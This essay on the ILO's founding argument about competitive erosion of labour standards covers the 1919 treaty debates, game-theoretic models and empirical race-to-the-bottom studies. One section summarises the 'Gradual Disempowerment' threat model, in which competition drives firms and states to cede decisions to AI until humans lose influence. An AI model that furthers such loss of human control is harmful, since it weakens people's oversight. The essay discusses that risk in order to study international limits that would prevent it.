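# International labour standards and the ILO as protection against competitive erosion, and what their record suggests for limits on delegating work to AI

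## The ILO, its founding argument and the question of delegating work to AI

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour and social policy, based in Geneva. Its members are states, but employers' and workers' organizations send their own delegates to its yearly conference, and these delegates vote alongside the governments. The conference writes treaties on matters such as working hours, child labour and safety at work, and each state then decides whether to accept them. The peace conference after the First World War created the ILO in 1919 as part of the Treaty of Versailles.

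One reason the ILO's founders gave for creating it was competition between countries. A state that protects its workers may lose trade to states that do not, and so may hesitate to protect them. A similar argument has recently appeared about artificial intelligence (AI). A country or firm that limits how much work and how many decisions it hands to AI systems may fall behind those that set no limits. Whether an international body could keep such limits in place is an open question, but the ILO's century of labour treaties offers some evidence.

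### The clause in the Preamble

The Preamble to the ILO's constitution bases lasting peace on social justice and describes labour conditions so harsh that the unrest they cause endangers world peace. The 1919 text, reprinted in the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Section I.—Organisation of labour*, then makes a different kind of argument, that a country which does not treat its workers humanely is "an obstacle in the way" of others that want to improve conditions at home.

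Suppose a country forbids its cotton mills to employ children. The mills must now hire adults at higher wages, so their cloth costs more to make. Mills across the border go on employing children. If buyers choose the cheaper cloth, the reforming country loses orders and perhaps jobs. Its mill owners can foresee this and will warn parliament before the law passes. The neighbouring country's failure to act is therefore enough to make reform harder.

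The politicians who defended the clause talked about trade, although its text never mentions it. Hansard (1919) records the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, telling the House of Commons on 3 July that low-paid countries had invaded the markets of the world, and that their degraded conditions made it difficult to improve conditions in Britain, above all on child labour. He worried particularly about "neutral markets", meaning third countries where British goods competed with goods made by cheaper labour. A British tariff would not have protected British goods in those countries.

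George Barnes, the British delegate who presented the scheme to the peace conference, was more careful. *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (Office of the Historian, 1919) records him saying that "the fear or the plea" of competition from lower-wage countries had often stopped improvements. He declined to judge whether the plea was valid, and remarked that the countries with the highest wages, such as America, were doing rather well in world competition.

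Barnes's wording separates two claims that the Preamble combines. The economic claim is that low standards abroad take trade away from countries with high standards. The political claim is that reforms fail because people believe this or find it useful to say so. The political claim can be true even if the economic one is false, because a groundless fear can still block reform. An international agreement would help in either case, but if the fear is groundless, good statistics might help nearly as much.

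### From Robert Owen to the association of 1900

The idea of regulating labour by international agreement was about a century old by then. In 1818 the Welsh industrialist Robert Owen proposed it to the European powers at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle and printed his appeals as *Two memorials on behalf of the working classes*, but nothing came of them. Two other employers, Charles Hindley in England and Daniel Legrand in Alsace, linked the idea to national reform. According to *Before Versailles*, a 1969 lecture by Morse, then the ILO's Director-General, they saw in the 1830s and 1840s that national labour laws would make little headway without coordinated action abroad, so they proposed labour treaties. *International Labour Organization* (2020), an article by Anita Ziegerhofer in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, reports that Legrand addressed memoranda to the parliaments and governments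 of France, England, Russia, Switzerland and other countries between 1838 and 1859.

Employers were the first to call for international labour standards. A manufacturer who wants to shorten the working day, but whose rivals will not, has an obvious interest in a rule that covers the rivals too. Workers' organizations had a different reason for seeking such rules. The International Workingmen's Association, founded in London in 1864, wanted an eight-hour day, a ban on labour by children under fourteen and an international minimum wage because workers needed them.

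Governments met in Berlin in 1890 and adopted resolutions on minimum labour standards. Ten years later reformers, led by the Swiss, founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, a private body of academics, politicians, officials, trade unionists and industrialists. It had a permanent office in Basel and some money from interested governments. In 1906 it secured two treaties at Berne, one of them banning the use of white phosphorus in matches. Rodgers, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The International Labour Organization and the Quest for Social Justice, 1919-2009*, note that workers supported the association because they hoped for better conditions and some control over market forces, while employers hoped to equalize the terms of competition so that trade could grow. But the association had influence in only a few European states and no effective way to ensure that its treaties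 were carried out, and many governments preferred bilateral deals.

### The labour commission of 1919

On 25 January 1919, a week into its work, the Paris Peace Conference set up a fifteen-member commission on labour. The members came from nine countries, and Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, chaired it. According to Morse, they wanted more than a charter of principles for the peace treaty, so they wrote the constitution of a permanent organization that could take up new problems as they arose, and attached a list of principles as a secondary matter. They worked from a British draft and finished in thirty-five sessions. Two disputes during those sessions determined what kind of body the ILO would be.

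The members agreed that employers and workers should vote independently of their governments, but disagreed about how many votes each of the three groups should have. The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations wanted one delegate apiece for government, employers and workers, because they thought workers would never trust a conference in which the government and the employers outnumbered them three to one. The British and Belgian delegations wanted two government delegates. They argued that governments would have to carry the conference's texts through their own legislatures, where a text that most governments opposed would fail.

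Émile Vandervelde, a Belgian socialist, added an argument based on the two-thirds majority the conference would need to adopt its texts. If the three groups had equal votes, governments and workers together would hold exactly two thirds, so a single government delegate siding with united employers could defeat any proposal. With two government delegates out of four, governments and workers would hold three quarters of the votes, and a proposal could pass even if up to a sixth of the government delegates voted against it. Vandervelde expected governments to lean towards the workers wherever unions were strong. The British plan won by a narrow majority.

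The ILO is "tripartite" in that governments, employers' organizations and workers' organizations all sit as members of the conference, and each delegate votes individually. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) still gives each country two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. To prevent governments from stacking their delegations, it also provides that if a government names an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, or the reverse, the one it named may speak but not vote.

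The other quarrel was over how far the conference could bind states. Under the British draft, each state would have had to accept every treaty the conference adopted unless its legislature objected within a year. The French and Italians wanted to oblige states to accept whether or not their legislatures approved, with a right of appeal to the League of Nations. The majority refused. In its report, printed with the minutes in the Office of the Historian volume, the commission predicted that many states would stay out, or resign from the League, rather than "jeopardise their national economic position" by carrying out the conference's decisions. Concern for a country's economic position was therefore used to argue both for common rules and against making them compulsory.

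The Americans raised a further difficulty. Most labour law in the United States belonged to the forty-eight states, and the federal government could not promise what it had no power to deliver. The commission thought the scheme would be almost fatally limited without so large an industrial country, and close to useless if it imposed no duties at all. A smaller group of American, British and Belgian delegates found the way out, and the ILO still uses the two instruments that came of it:

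- A **convention** is a treaty. Each government must bring it before its parliament or other competent authority. If that authority consents, the government ratifies the convention, which means that it formally accepts the convention as binding. A convention binds only the states that ratify it.
- A **recommendation** is guidance. It too goes before the national authorities, but states cannot ratify it and it does not bind them.

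Under the 1919 text, a federal state with limited treaty powers could treat a convention as only a recommendation. Barnes told the peace conference that this was bad, regrettable and unavoidable. He had also lost some of his earlier faith in penalties. The plan kept economic measures in reserve against a state that persistently broke a convention it had ratified, but it relied mainly on inquiry and publicity. The ILO committees now known as the supervisory bodies continue that inquiry and publicity.

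A state that ratifies nothing therefore takes on few duties and remains the kind of obstacle that the Preamble describes. The founders knew this, and Barnes mentioned a partial answer, a convention that would take effect only once a certain number of states had adopted it. Vandervelde worried about the absence of the defeated powers, since rules that covered only some of the great industrial countries would be partly ineffective. At its opening meeting in Washington, in October 1919, the ILO's conference voted unanimously to admit Germany and Austria.

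Poorer countries saw a different danger. Lord Sinha, speaking for India, feared that public opinion elsewhere would push his country into standards that did not fit its conditions and would harm its interests. He accepted the scheme because of a late addition requiring the conference to make allowances for countries with a different climate or less developed industry, and to suggest modifications for them. This was a fair answer to India's worry, but it left open part of the gap in standards that British manufacturers had in mind when they complained of low-paid competition.

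### Revolution, war service and justice

Fear of revolution was also a motive, and may have been a stronger one than competition. Edward Phelan, who helped draft the ILO's constitution and later directed the organization, recalled the events of 1919 in an article thirty years later, which Rodgers and colleagues quote at length. He described the Bolshevik revolution in Russia, Béla Kun's regime in Hungary, the shop stewards undermining union leaders in Britain, and the millions of armed men about to come home after being made extravagant promises. The French premier, Georges Clemenceau, moved thousands of troops into Paris during the peace conference in case of riots. Phelan wrote that labour got its prominent place in the treaty because of this alarm, and that the conference accepted the commission's proposals without much concern for the generalities of the Preamble. He had reason to flatter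 a document he had helped write, so his testimony that the statesmen hardly cared about its opening deserves some weight. Ziegerhofer likewise writes in 1914-1918-online that attempts to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria sped up the drafting.

Governments also owed something to the unions and their members. Labour representatives had met at Leeds, Stockholm and Berne during the war and demanded that the peace guarantee minimum standards and union rights, in return for what workers had done in the factories and at the front. Lloyd George acknowledged this obligation in a speech recorded in Hansard, saying that the working class made up at least three quarters of the victorious armies and had won a corner of its own in the treaty.

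The founding argument also appealed to justice. The list of principles that the commission attached, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—General principles (Art. 427)*, starts from the idea that labour is not "merely" a commodity, and goes on to include the right of association and a wage that supports a reasonable standard of life. These claims would hold even without foreign trade.

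Fear of revolution explains why the powers acted in 1919 rather than 1909. Justice and gratitude explain why they thought workers should have better conditions, but a parliament can grant these by itself. Of these motives, competition gives the clearest reason for wanting other countries to act at the same time.

### The argument about AI

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people previously handled. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that enough delegation could leave humanity without influence over its own future, even if no AI system seizes power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well at present, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes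 has a reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI replaces people step by step, this dependence on people weakens. Competition drives the process, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose ground to firms that cede control to AI, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

The remedies they consider include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on the revenue AI generates. Each requires giving up something of value, and the incentive to evade it grows with the sacrifice. Such limits are also much less effective unless most countries adopt them. If some countries forgo the economic gains to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose populations have the least say. Success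 therefore depends on international coordination under growing pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues do not expect to hold indefinitely. They think such limits will serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to something more robust.

The AI argument resembles the Preamble's but goes a step further. The worry in 1919 was that a country would not dare to reform. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country may dare to set limits and keep them, yet lose so much international influence that its example no longer counts for much. They are forecasting from incentives, and nobody can yet check the forecast against a long record. The labour argument can be checked against such a record, starting with the case of a single country deciding whether to go first.

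## Why one country hesitates to protect workers alone

### What a protection costs

A government that wants shorter hours or safer factories can begin by estimating how much more its goods will cost to make. The answer depends on labour's share of total cost, on how much dearer an hour of labour becomes, and on whether workers produce more in that hour than before. If w is the rise in labour cost per hour and g the rise in output per hour, then

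rise in unit cost ≈ labour share × [(1 + w) / (1 + g) − 1]

As an illustration, suppose labour makes up 30 per cent of a firm's costs, a new rule makes labour 10 per cent more expensive, and productivity rises by 4 per cent because rested workers make fewer mistakes. Labour cost per unit then rises by about 5.8 per cent (1.10 divided by 1.04), and total cost per unit by about 1.7 per cent. If labour made up 60 per cent of costs, as it might in a sewing workshop, total cost per unit would rise by about 3.5 per cent. If productivity rose by 10 per cent instead of 4, the rule would not raise unit costs.

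The effect of a 1.7 per cent cost increase on producers depends on who pays it. The economist Paul Krugman discusses this in *What Should Trade Negotiators Negotiate About?* (1997), a review of research on common standards. If one country acts alone, the world price of the product stays the same and the country's producers bear the whole cost. If many countries act together, the price rises and consumers bear part of it. For a mill whose profit is 5 per cent of its price, a cost increase of 1.7 per cent that it cannot pass on takes away about a third of the profit. Its owner may well oppose a national law but tolerate the same rule if it applies internationally.

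### Two games that look alike

Heintz (2019) notes that the problem is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In the example below, two countries, A and B, sell the same goods. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
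| A protects | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A does not | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B protects its workers, A gets a payoff of 3 by undercutting B and only 2 by matching it. If B does not protect its workers, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by protecting alone. B reasons in the same way, so neither protects and both get 1, when they could have had 2. Proof that B is keeping its word does not give A a reason to protect, because A gets its highest payoff by undercutting an honest partner. If a fine or tariff lowers a country's payoff by more than 1 when it fails to protect, protecting is the better choice whatever the other country does.

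In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the others will also restrain themselves. The legal scholar Alan Hyde argues that labour standards fit this description. The payoffs below come from his paper *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards* (2004). The title refers to Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone.

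**Assurance game**

| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A does not | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a country earns by undercutting a partner that protects, which is now 1 instead of 3. If A knows that B will protect, A wants to protect too, without any threat of punishment. But A still gets nothing if it protects and B does not. With these payoffs, A should protect if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. The two countries therefore need credible information about each other, such as honest reports on whether factories obey the law. The founders' reliance on inquiry and publicity suits an assurance game much better than a prisoner's dilemma.

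Hyde's example is child labour in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. He assumes that all three would be richer in the long run if their children went to school. But if two of them ended child labour, the third could attract some foreign investment by keeping its children at work, and fear of this may deter all three from ending it. John Stuart Mill described this problem in 1832, writing of child labour that no individual has an interest in following the rule "unless he has some security that others will do so too". According to Hyde, the economist Kaushik Basu remarked in 1999 that labour standards might help countries stuck in this kind of poor outcome.

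The size of that investment matters a good deal. If T is the payoff from undercutting, a country should protect only if it puts the chance that its partner will protect above 1/(3 − T). At T = 1 it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, and at T = 1.5 more than 67 per cent. At T = 2 even certainty is not enough, and above 2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Hyde's case for the assurance game therefore depends on his assumption that the gains from schooling outweigh whatever a country could earn by cheating. He concedes that this assumption may fail where rulers live off the existing investment, or where people are too poor to wait for the benefits. The same convention could therefore be an assurance game for one government and a prisoner's dilemma for its neighbour.

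Countries can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if it is repeated, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. This works fairly well for tariffs, where a country can answer a broken promise by withdrawing its own concession. Hyde points out that a country has no such easy response when another lowers its labour standards. If Bangladesh lets children back into its factories, India achieves nothing by doing the same.

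### More than two countries

When many countries compete, each government has to consider how much of its competition a standard covers. Let b be what a country gains at home from the standard and L what it would lose if it adopted the standard and none of its competitors did. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the share of competitors' output that the standard covers, the country will join once that share reaches 1 − b/L. A country that gains 6 and stands to lose 10 will wait until the standard covers 40 per cent of its competitors' output. A country will act alone if b is at least as large as L.

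If five exporters are of equal size, each of a country's four rivals accounts for a quarter of rival output. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The country with a threshold of 0 adopts the standard, which is enough for the next country to adopt it, and so on until all five have joined. If the second country's threshold is 50 instead of 25, the first country still adopts the standard, but this covers only 25 per cent of rival output for each of the others, so one country's slightly greater caution keeps all four out.

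A pact between two countries can restart the process. If the two countries whose thresholds are now 50 per cent agree to join together, each meets its threshold, because two of the other four countries (the original adopter and its partner) are taking part. The remaining two then follow. A state can make a similar offer on its own through conditional ratification, which takes effect only once named competitors have also ratified. Some European states tried this with the eight-hour convention of 1919.

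Laboratory games give some support to the emphasis on small groups. In the experiments Hyde reviews, pairs nearly always reached the best outcome of an assurance game, while groups of 14 to 16 had reached the worst after three rounds, as groups of six often did. Appointing a leader to urge the better choice made little difference. But in a strict assurance game a single defector can spoil the result for everyone, as if every country had a threshold of 100 per cent. Governments may have lower thresholds, and they can negotiate for years and inspect one another. Hyde infers that treaties between two or three trading partners can build confidence, and that ILO conventions can serve as a common reference point but are probably not enough by themselves to move a large group.

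He also cites a study by Nancy Chau and Ravi Kanbur, who found that countries tend to ratify core labour conventions that their peers have ratified, where peers are countries with similar exports, region and level of development. This pattern fits the threshold model, but it would also appear if countries were simply imitating their peers.

If one exporter produces 60 per cent of the output that competes with a country's own and does not join a shared labour standard, the standard can cover at most 40 per cent of that output, however many small states join. Chau and Kanbur (2006), in *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom*, modelled poor countries competing to sell to rich ones and found that the outcome depends on the relative size of the large exporters, the fringe of small exporters, and how demand in the rich countries responds to price.

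### The economists' objections

This argument assumes that a country loses by protecting its workers alone, which many economists doubt. If the payoff for protecting alone in the assurance game were 1.2 instead of 0, each country would do best to protect its workers regardless of what the other did, and neither would need a treaty.

The classical objection, as Krugman presents it, is that a country gains from trade because foreign prices differ from its own, whatever the cause. A country that exports aircraft and imports clothing gains as much from clothes made cheaply in sweatshops as from clothes made cheaply by better machines. A rule that prevents more harm than it causes is therefore worth having even if no other country adopts it, because the country as a whole gains even though the mill owner may lose profit.

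Workers may also pay for the protection themselves through slower wage growth. In the earlier example, labour cost rose by 10 per cent and productivity by 4 per cent. If slower wage growth limits the rise in labour cost to 4 per cent, unit cost does not change. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, model world production with wages that adjust in this way. In their model, improving working conditions by a small percentage lowers wages by the same percentage in a country that does not trade. Wages fall by less in a trading country because foreign buyers bear part of the cost, so governments there set standards that are stricter than they would be without trade, and stricter than is efficient.

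In the model, a country's standards erode only when it competes with countries whose workers have similar skills. Each new competitor of this kind weakens the standards, and with enough of them the standards fall back towards, but not below, the level the country would have chosen without trade. These results assume that wages adjust until everyone has work and that employers already offer the mix of pay and conditions workers would choose. The second assumption is doubtful when a worker cannot judge how poisonous a paint is or lives in a town with only one mill. Slower wage growth also does not compensate the family of a child who loses a job.

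Exchange rates provide another adjustment. If a rule raises costs by 1.7 per cent across all of a country's exports, foreigners buy less and demand for its currency falls. If the currency then falls by about 1.7 per cent, export prices abroad return to their old level, at least where firms use few imported materials, while the population pays slightly more for imports. But this works poorly for a rule that affects a single industry, because the currency will hardly move. A cotton town could lose its mills even if national exports held up. The adjustment does not work at all while the government keeps the exchange rate fixed.

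Differences in income raise a further objection. Krugman reports the argument of Jagdish Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan that countries with the same values will choose different standards if one is much poorer, because what rich countries regard as basic may be an expensive luxury elsewhere. A single rule would then make the poor country adopt more protection than it would choose at its present income. This argument is strong for wages and minor workplace comforts but much weaker for forced labour, where the person harmed has had no say in the choice.

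In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger trace the problem to trade agreements. A government that can set tariffs freely can help an industry with a tariff, so it has no reason to distort its labour law. Once it has promised to keep the tariff low, it can weaken its labour law instead. Bagwell and Staiger propose holding governments to the amount of market access they have promised foreign sellers, while letting them choose how to provide it. A government that raised a labour standard could then raise a tariff to compensate, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) would need no list of minimum labour standards. WTO rules already allow complaints against domestic policies that undo a tariff promise without breaking a specific rule. But Bagwell and Staiger count only 14 such cases among more than 250 proceedings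 between 1947 and 1995, and none explicitly concerned labour standards.

In *It's a Question of Market Access* (2002), Bagwell and Staiger, writing with the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis, distinguish a race to the bottom, in which governments lower standards, from "regulatory chill", in which they refrain from raising them. The concern in the ILO's Preamble is regulatory chill. The paper allows for one case in which low standards abroad can directly cause it. When two countries export to a third, each may hold its standards down to win sales there, and both might gain from an agreement to raise them. This is Lloyd George's worry about neutral markets. However, buyers in the third country would lose, and the agreement would be a net loss when measured by the combined aims of the three governments. That calculation counts only effects that pass through prices, so it leaves out concern for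 the workers themselves, which is a reason to want the agreement.

Krugman makes the classical case but admits that it may not settle the political question. Politicians tend to listen to producers more than to consumers, and producers bear the whole cost of a rule that their country adopts alone. Industry can also exploit the public's mistaken belief that countries compete as firms do. An international standard might take that argument away, just as trade treaties help governments resist demands for tariffs that would hurt their own citizens. Barnes made a similar point in 1919 about the fear, or the plea, of competition. Krugman finds it hard to know where this reasoning should stop, since it could justify international control over almost any domestic law.

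### Common standards as protectionism

In the 1990s several rich countries, especially the United States, tried to bring labour standards under WTO rules. *The global labour standards controversy* (Singh and Zammit, 2000) describes proposals that would have allowed punitive trade measures against countries judged to violate core standards. Developing countries would have been the most likely targets, and they called the plans protectionist in intent and effect. A clothing firm in a rich country that cannot compete with foreign wages would benefit from a rule that raised them. It could argue that the rule helps foreign workers, even though some of them would lose their jobs.

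Developing countries blocked the proposals at the WTO's 1996 and 1999 ministerial meetings. The 1996 declaration, which OUPblog quotes, rejects the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and says that nobody may question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. Developing countries had some reason to suspect protectionism. The United States already tied certain tariff reductions for poor countries to workers' rights, and Hyde writes that the programme had always involved heavy political interference.

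Defenders of common standards reply that a country can respect core labour rights and still pay low wages. In the early 2000s, those rights were freedom of association and collective bargaining, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. According to *Workers' Rights*, a Brookings commentary from that period, workers who are free to organize can bargain for the mix of pay, hours and safety that their productivity allows, whereas an international minimum replaces their judgment with outsiders'. The commentary admits that poor workers bargain from a weak position. It also treats safety at work as a matter of trade-offs, but in 2022 the ILO added a safe and healthy working environment to its core principles, which made the distinction between rights and working conditions less clear.

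Some economists argue that violating core rights does not make a country more competitive. Martin and Maskus (1999), in *Core Labor Standards and Competitiveness*, show that if an export industry shuts out a group of workers, it employs fewer people and produces less. Employers who use their power over the labour market to hold wages down also hire fewer workers and produce less. Child labour fits this argument less well, because an industry that needs little skill may save money by employing children.

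Where the argument holds, it weakens both the charge of protectionism and the case the founders made in 1919. If a country gains no advantage by suppressing unions, its rivals have no competitive reason to fear that it will. The case for a treaty then rests on justice, or on correcting a mistaken fear. Hyde, in *The International Labor Organization in the Stag Hunt for Global Labor Rights*, accepts this and advises the ILO to concentrate on raising low standards that bring no comparative advantage, since countries resist giving up those that do. Competition gives countries the clearest reason to act together on hours and labour costs, but on these issues poor countries also have the most reason to suspect their richer partners' motives.

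Developing countries could reduce that suspicion by negotiating the rules among themselves. They often compete more closely with one another than with rich countries. In *Racing to the bottom*, Chan and Ross stress this rivalry in labour-intensive manufacturing. They also find that labour movements in the developing world disagree about linking trade to labour standards, so the governments that opposed the link did not speak for all their workers. Hyde's earlier paper favours agreements among countries at a similar level of development. It would be hard to accuse Bangladesh and Pakistan, for example, of making such an agreement to protect American textile mills. The agreement would still need to include the largest exporters, or its members would face much the same competition as before.

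## Whether trade and investment competition has lowered labour standards

If countries with high labour standards lose trade to countries with low ones, governments can be expected to protect workers less as trade and foreign investment grow. Researchers could not test this properly until the 2000s, because nobody had yearly figures on how well most governments respected workers' rights. The political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno then scored countries for the years up to 2002 on 37 ways of violating trade union rights, such as restricting strikes or collective bargaining. They used reports by the US State Department, two ILO committees and an international confederation of trade unions.

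Scores fell in many countries from the mid-1980s while foreign investment rose, but this does not show that investment caused the decline. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) compares 1990 with 2000 and finds that the countries where foreign investment grew most had not weakened union rights more than the rest. Trade and labour protections have also grown together. European trade expanded quickly between 1870 and 1914, as did labour law. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, for example, and France limited the working hours of women and children in 1892.

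### How to detect a race

To find out whether countries lower their standards in response to one another, researchers use a spatial regression, a statistical method for estimating how places influence one another. In simplified form, the equation is

own standard = ρ × weighted average of rivals' standards + effects of the country's own circumstances + error

The weights represent how much each rival matters. Suppose a country has three rivals with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the first rival's score falls by 4 points while the others stay the same. The rivals' weighted average falls by 2 points. If ρ is 0.4, the country's own score falls by 0.8 points, and if ρ is zero, it does not change.

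A positive ρ is necessary for a race to the bottom but does not prove one. Improvements that spread from country to country would also produce a positive ρ, so the direction of movement matters too. Common shocks are a bigger problem because they can produce a positive ρ without any competition. If a debt crisis leads a dozen governments to restrict unions in the same year, their scores fall together although none is reacting to the others. Rivals also influence each other, so a simple correlation cannot separate country A's effect on country B from B's effect on A.

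Researchers try to solve both problems with an instrument, a variable that affects the rivals' standards and can affect the country under study only through them. One possible instrument is a left-wing party's victory in a rival country, which may strengthen unions there but should not directly change labour policy elsewhere. Researchers first predict the rivals' standards from those countries' politics, then check whether the standards of the country under study follow the predicted values. The method fails if the same events change governments in several countries at once, as the collapse of communism did.

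### Erosion in enforcement

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied this approach to 135 countries over 17 years. They found that a country tends to cut its labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

An earlier working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), estimated the size of the effect in a different sample, 148 countries over 18 years. It used Mosley and Uno's scores and weighted each foreign country by its gross domestic product (GDP), on the reasoning that governments watch large economies more closely and that large economies attract more investment. It estimated ρ at 0.41, so if standards in the rest of the world fell by 2.4 points (one standard deviation),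 a country's own score would fall by about 1 point, or 3.8 per cent of the average score.

This effect is modest for a single year, but in the same equation about three quarters of a country's score carries over to the next year. A permanent one-point fall in other countries' scores would therefore lower a country's own score by 0.41 points in the first year and by about 1.6 points eventually. Because the response would be larger than the original fall, standards would spiral downwards everywhere, so the estimate is more believable as a short-run response than as a forecast.

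Of the 37 violations in the index, 21 concern the law, such as a statute that bars some workers from striking. The others concern practice, such as an employer's breach of a right that the law grants. The two parts are only weakly correlated (0.2), so a country can have good statutes and poor enforcement. With GDP weights, Davies and Vadlamannati found a clear effect on practice but no effect on law that they could distinguish from zero. With two other sets of weights, they found effects on both, and the effect on practice was larger.

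If competition erodes labour standards, enforcement will probably weaken before the laws do. Repealing a labour law usually takes a vote in parliament and may attract criticism abroad. A government that wants to please investors can more quietly send out fewer inspectors or ignore complaints. Other governments may lack the money to enforce their laws, and the data cannot always distinguish them from governments that choose not to. Reported violations can also increase when conditions improve, because workers who are less afraid complain more often.

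Davies and Vadlamannati also split the countries at the median score. Among those with weaker standards, a one-standard-deviation fall in the group's average led a country to lower its overall score by 5.1 per cent. Among those with stronger standards, only practice fell, by 0.8 per cent. They found the expected pattern in Latin America and, for practice only, in the Middle East and North Africa, but no effect in Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. In Asia, countries seemed to move in opposite directions, but this result disappeared when they excluded China and India.

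Davies and Vadlamannati's main result changes when they allow each year its own average level, a common way to remove worldwide shocks. The estimate of ρ then turns strongly negative, which they explain as an artefact. Suppose three equally large countries score 10, 20 and 30 in a given year. Their rivals' average scores are then 25, 20 and 15, so the country with the best standards automatically has the rivals with the lowest average. Comparisons within a single year therefore produce a negative relationship even if no countries compete.

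They replaced the yearly averages with a steady trend, which avoids the artefact but removes worldwide shocks less completely. This matters a good deal with GDP weights, because small countries such as Bolivia and Senegal then have almost the same rivals' average, close to the world average, whatever they export. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether countries move with the world over time. Competition would produce that pattern, but so would a change in economic fashion, unless the instruments remove its influence.

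### Rivals in export markets

In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) tried to identify each country's actual rivals by comparing what every pair of countries exports. They used product groups detailed enough to separate wood products from steel. Zhiyuan Wang had earlier found evidence of a race using only ten broad categories, one of which contains both. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also gave more weight to rivals with a large share of world exports in the products that both countries sell, so Cambodia is more sensitive in their measure to changes in China than China is to changes in Cambodia.

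They also dropped the usual assumption that every country faces the same total amount of competition, under which North Korea would be as exposed to world markets as South Korea. In their main test they kept only the cases in which the labour practices of a country's rivals, taken together, had worsened since the previous year, because any race to the bottom should be visible in those cases.

In the first stage of the estimate, they predicted rivals' practices from how democratic those countries were and whether their governments leaned left or right. They did this with two datasets on union rights in practice. Mosley's covers 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and the other scores 144 countries from 0 to 4 between 1994 and 2010.

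Neither set showed a race. The estimated effect of rivals' practices was 0.004 in the first, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.025. In the second it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. These estimates are not directly comparable with Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41, because the two pairs of researchers scaled the rivals' average differently.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi varied nearly every choice in their analysis. They included years in which rivals improved, ignored the volume of exports, used finer product groups, and looked separately at poorer countries and at non-democracies. None of these changes produced evidence of a race to the bottom. They found a weak positive result in one data set only when they returned to the ten broad categories, which can wrongly group sellers of quite different goods as competitors.

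Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested for regulatory chill. Nobody can directly observe a law that a government decided not to pass, but if fear of competition is holding reform back, a country should become more willing to reform once its main rivals have improved their own practices. They found no sign of this. But the test would probably miss some kinds of chill. A government that is waiting for three quarters of its competitors to move will not respond when the first few do, so the data would show no reaction even though competition caused the delay.

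### Competition for investment

A country may face little pressure from rival exporters and still compete for new factories. In 1993 the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon in France to Cambuslang in Scotland. Britain was then advertising its flexible rules on hiring and firing, and a Hoover executive mentioned France's higher non-wage labour costs as a factor. The French government called the move social dumping and asked the European Commission to investigate.

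Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, examined whether such cases are part of a pattern, using data from 1985 to 2007 for 26 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. He measured employment protection with a 0-to-6 OECD index of the rules on dismissing staff and employing temporary workers. The average fell from 2.45 to 2.04 over the period.

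Olney tested two steps of the argument separately. In the first test, he found that American companies do more business in countries that relax these rules. The effect was largest for factories that ship their output back to the United States and smallest for those that sell to local customers. We would expect this pattern if the rules influence where companies invest, because a factory that serves French shoppers has a reason to stay near France, while one that serves Americans can choose among many countries.

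He also found that countries relax their rules when their competitors do. This held whether he weighted all competitors equally or gave more weight to nearby countries or to those with many of the factories that are easiest to move. He used the ruling party's politics and the share of workers in unions as instruments.

Olney's result concerns written law, where Davies and Vadlamannati found the weaker response. Both findings can hold if rich countries generally enforce their labour laws, because a government that wants to offer employers looser rules must then change the law. But Olney's result could also reflect a fashion for flexible labour markets that spread through the rich countries at the same time. He designed his instruments to deal with this problem, though they may not do so completely, because union membership was falling in many of these countries at once. However, the countries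 did not all move in the same direction, as France and New Zealand tightened their rules while Germany and Spain relaxed theirs. People also disagree more about the value of employment protection than about the right to join a union, and Olney leaves open whether the decline in protection was undesirable.

Im and McLaren asked a different question, whether union rights weaken as foreign investment becomes easier to obtain. Two countries may copy each other's labour standards closely without changing them much, if neither is under pressure to lower them. For 1985 to 2002, Im and McLaren predicted each country's foreign investment from where its investors originally came from and how much those investors were putting into other countries. They found that foreign investment had no significant average effect on union rights.

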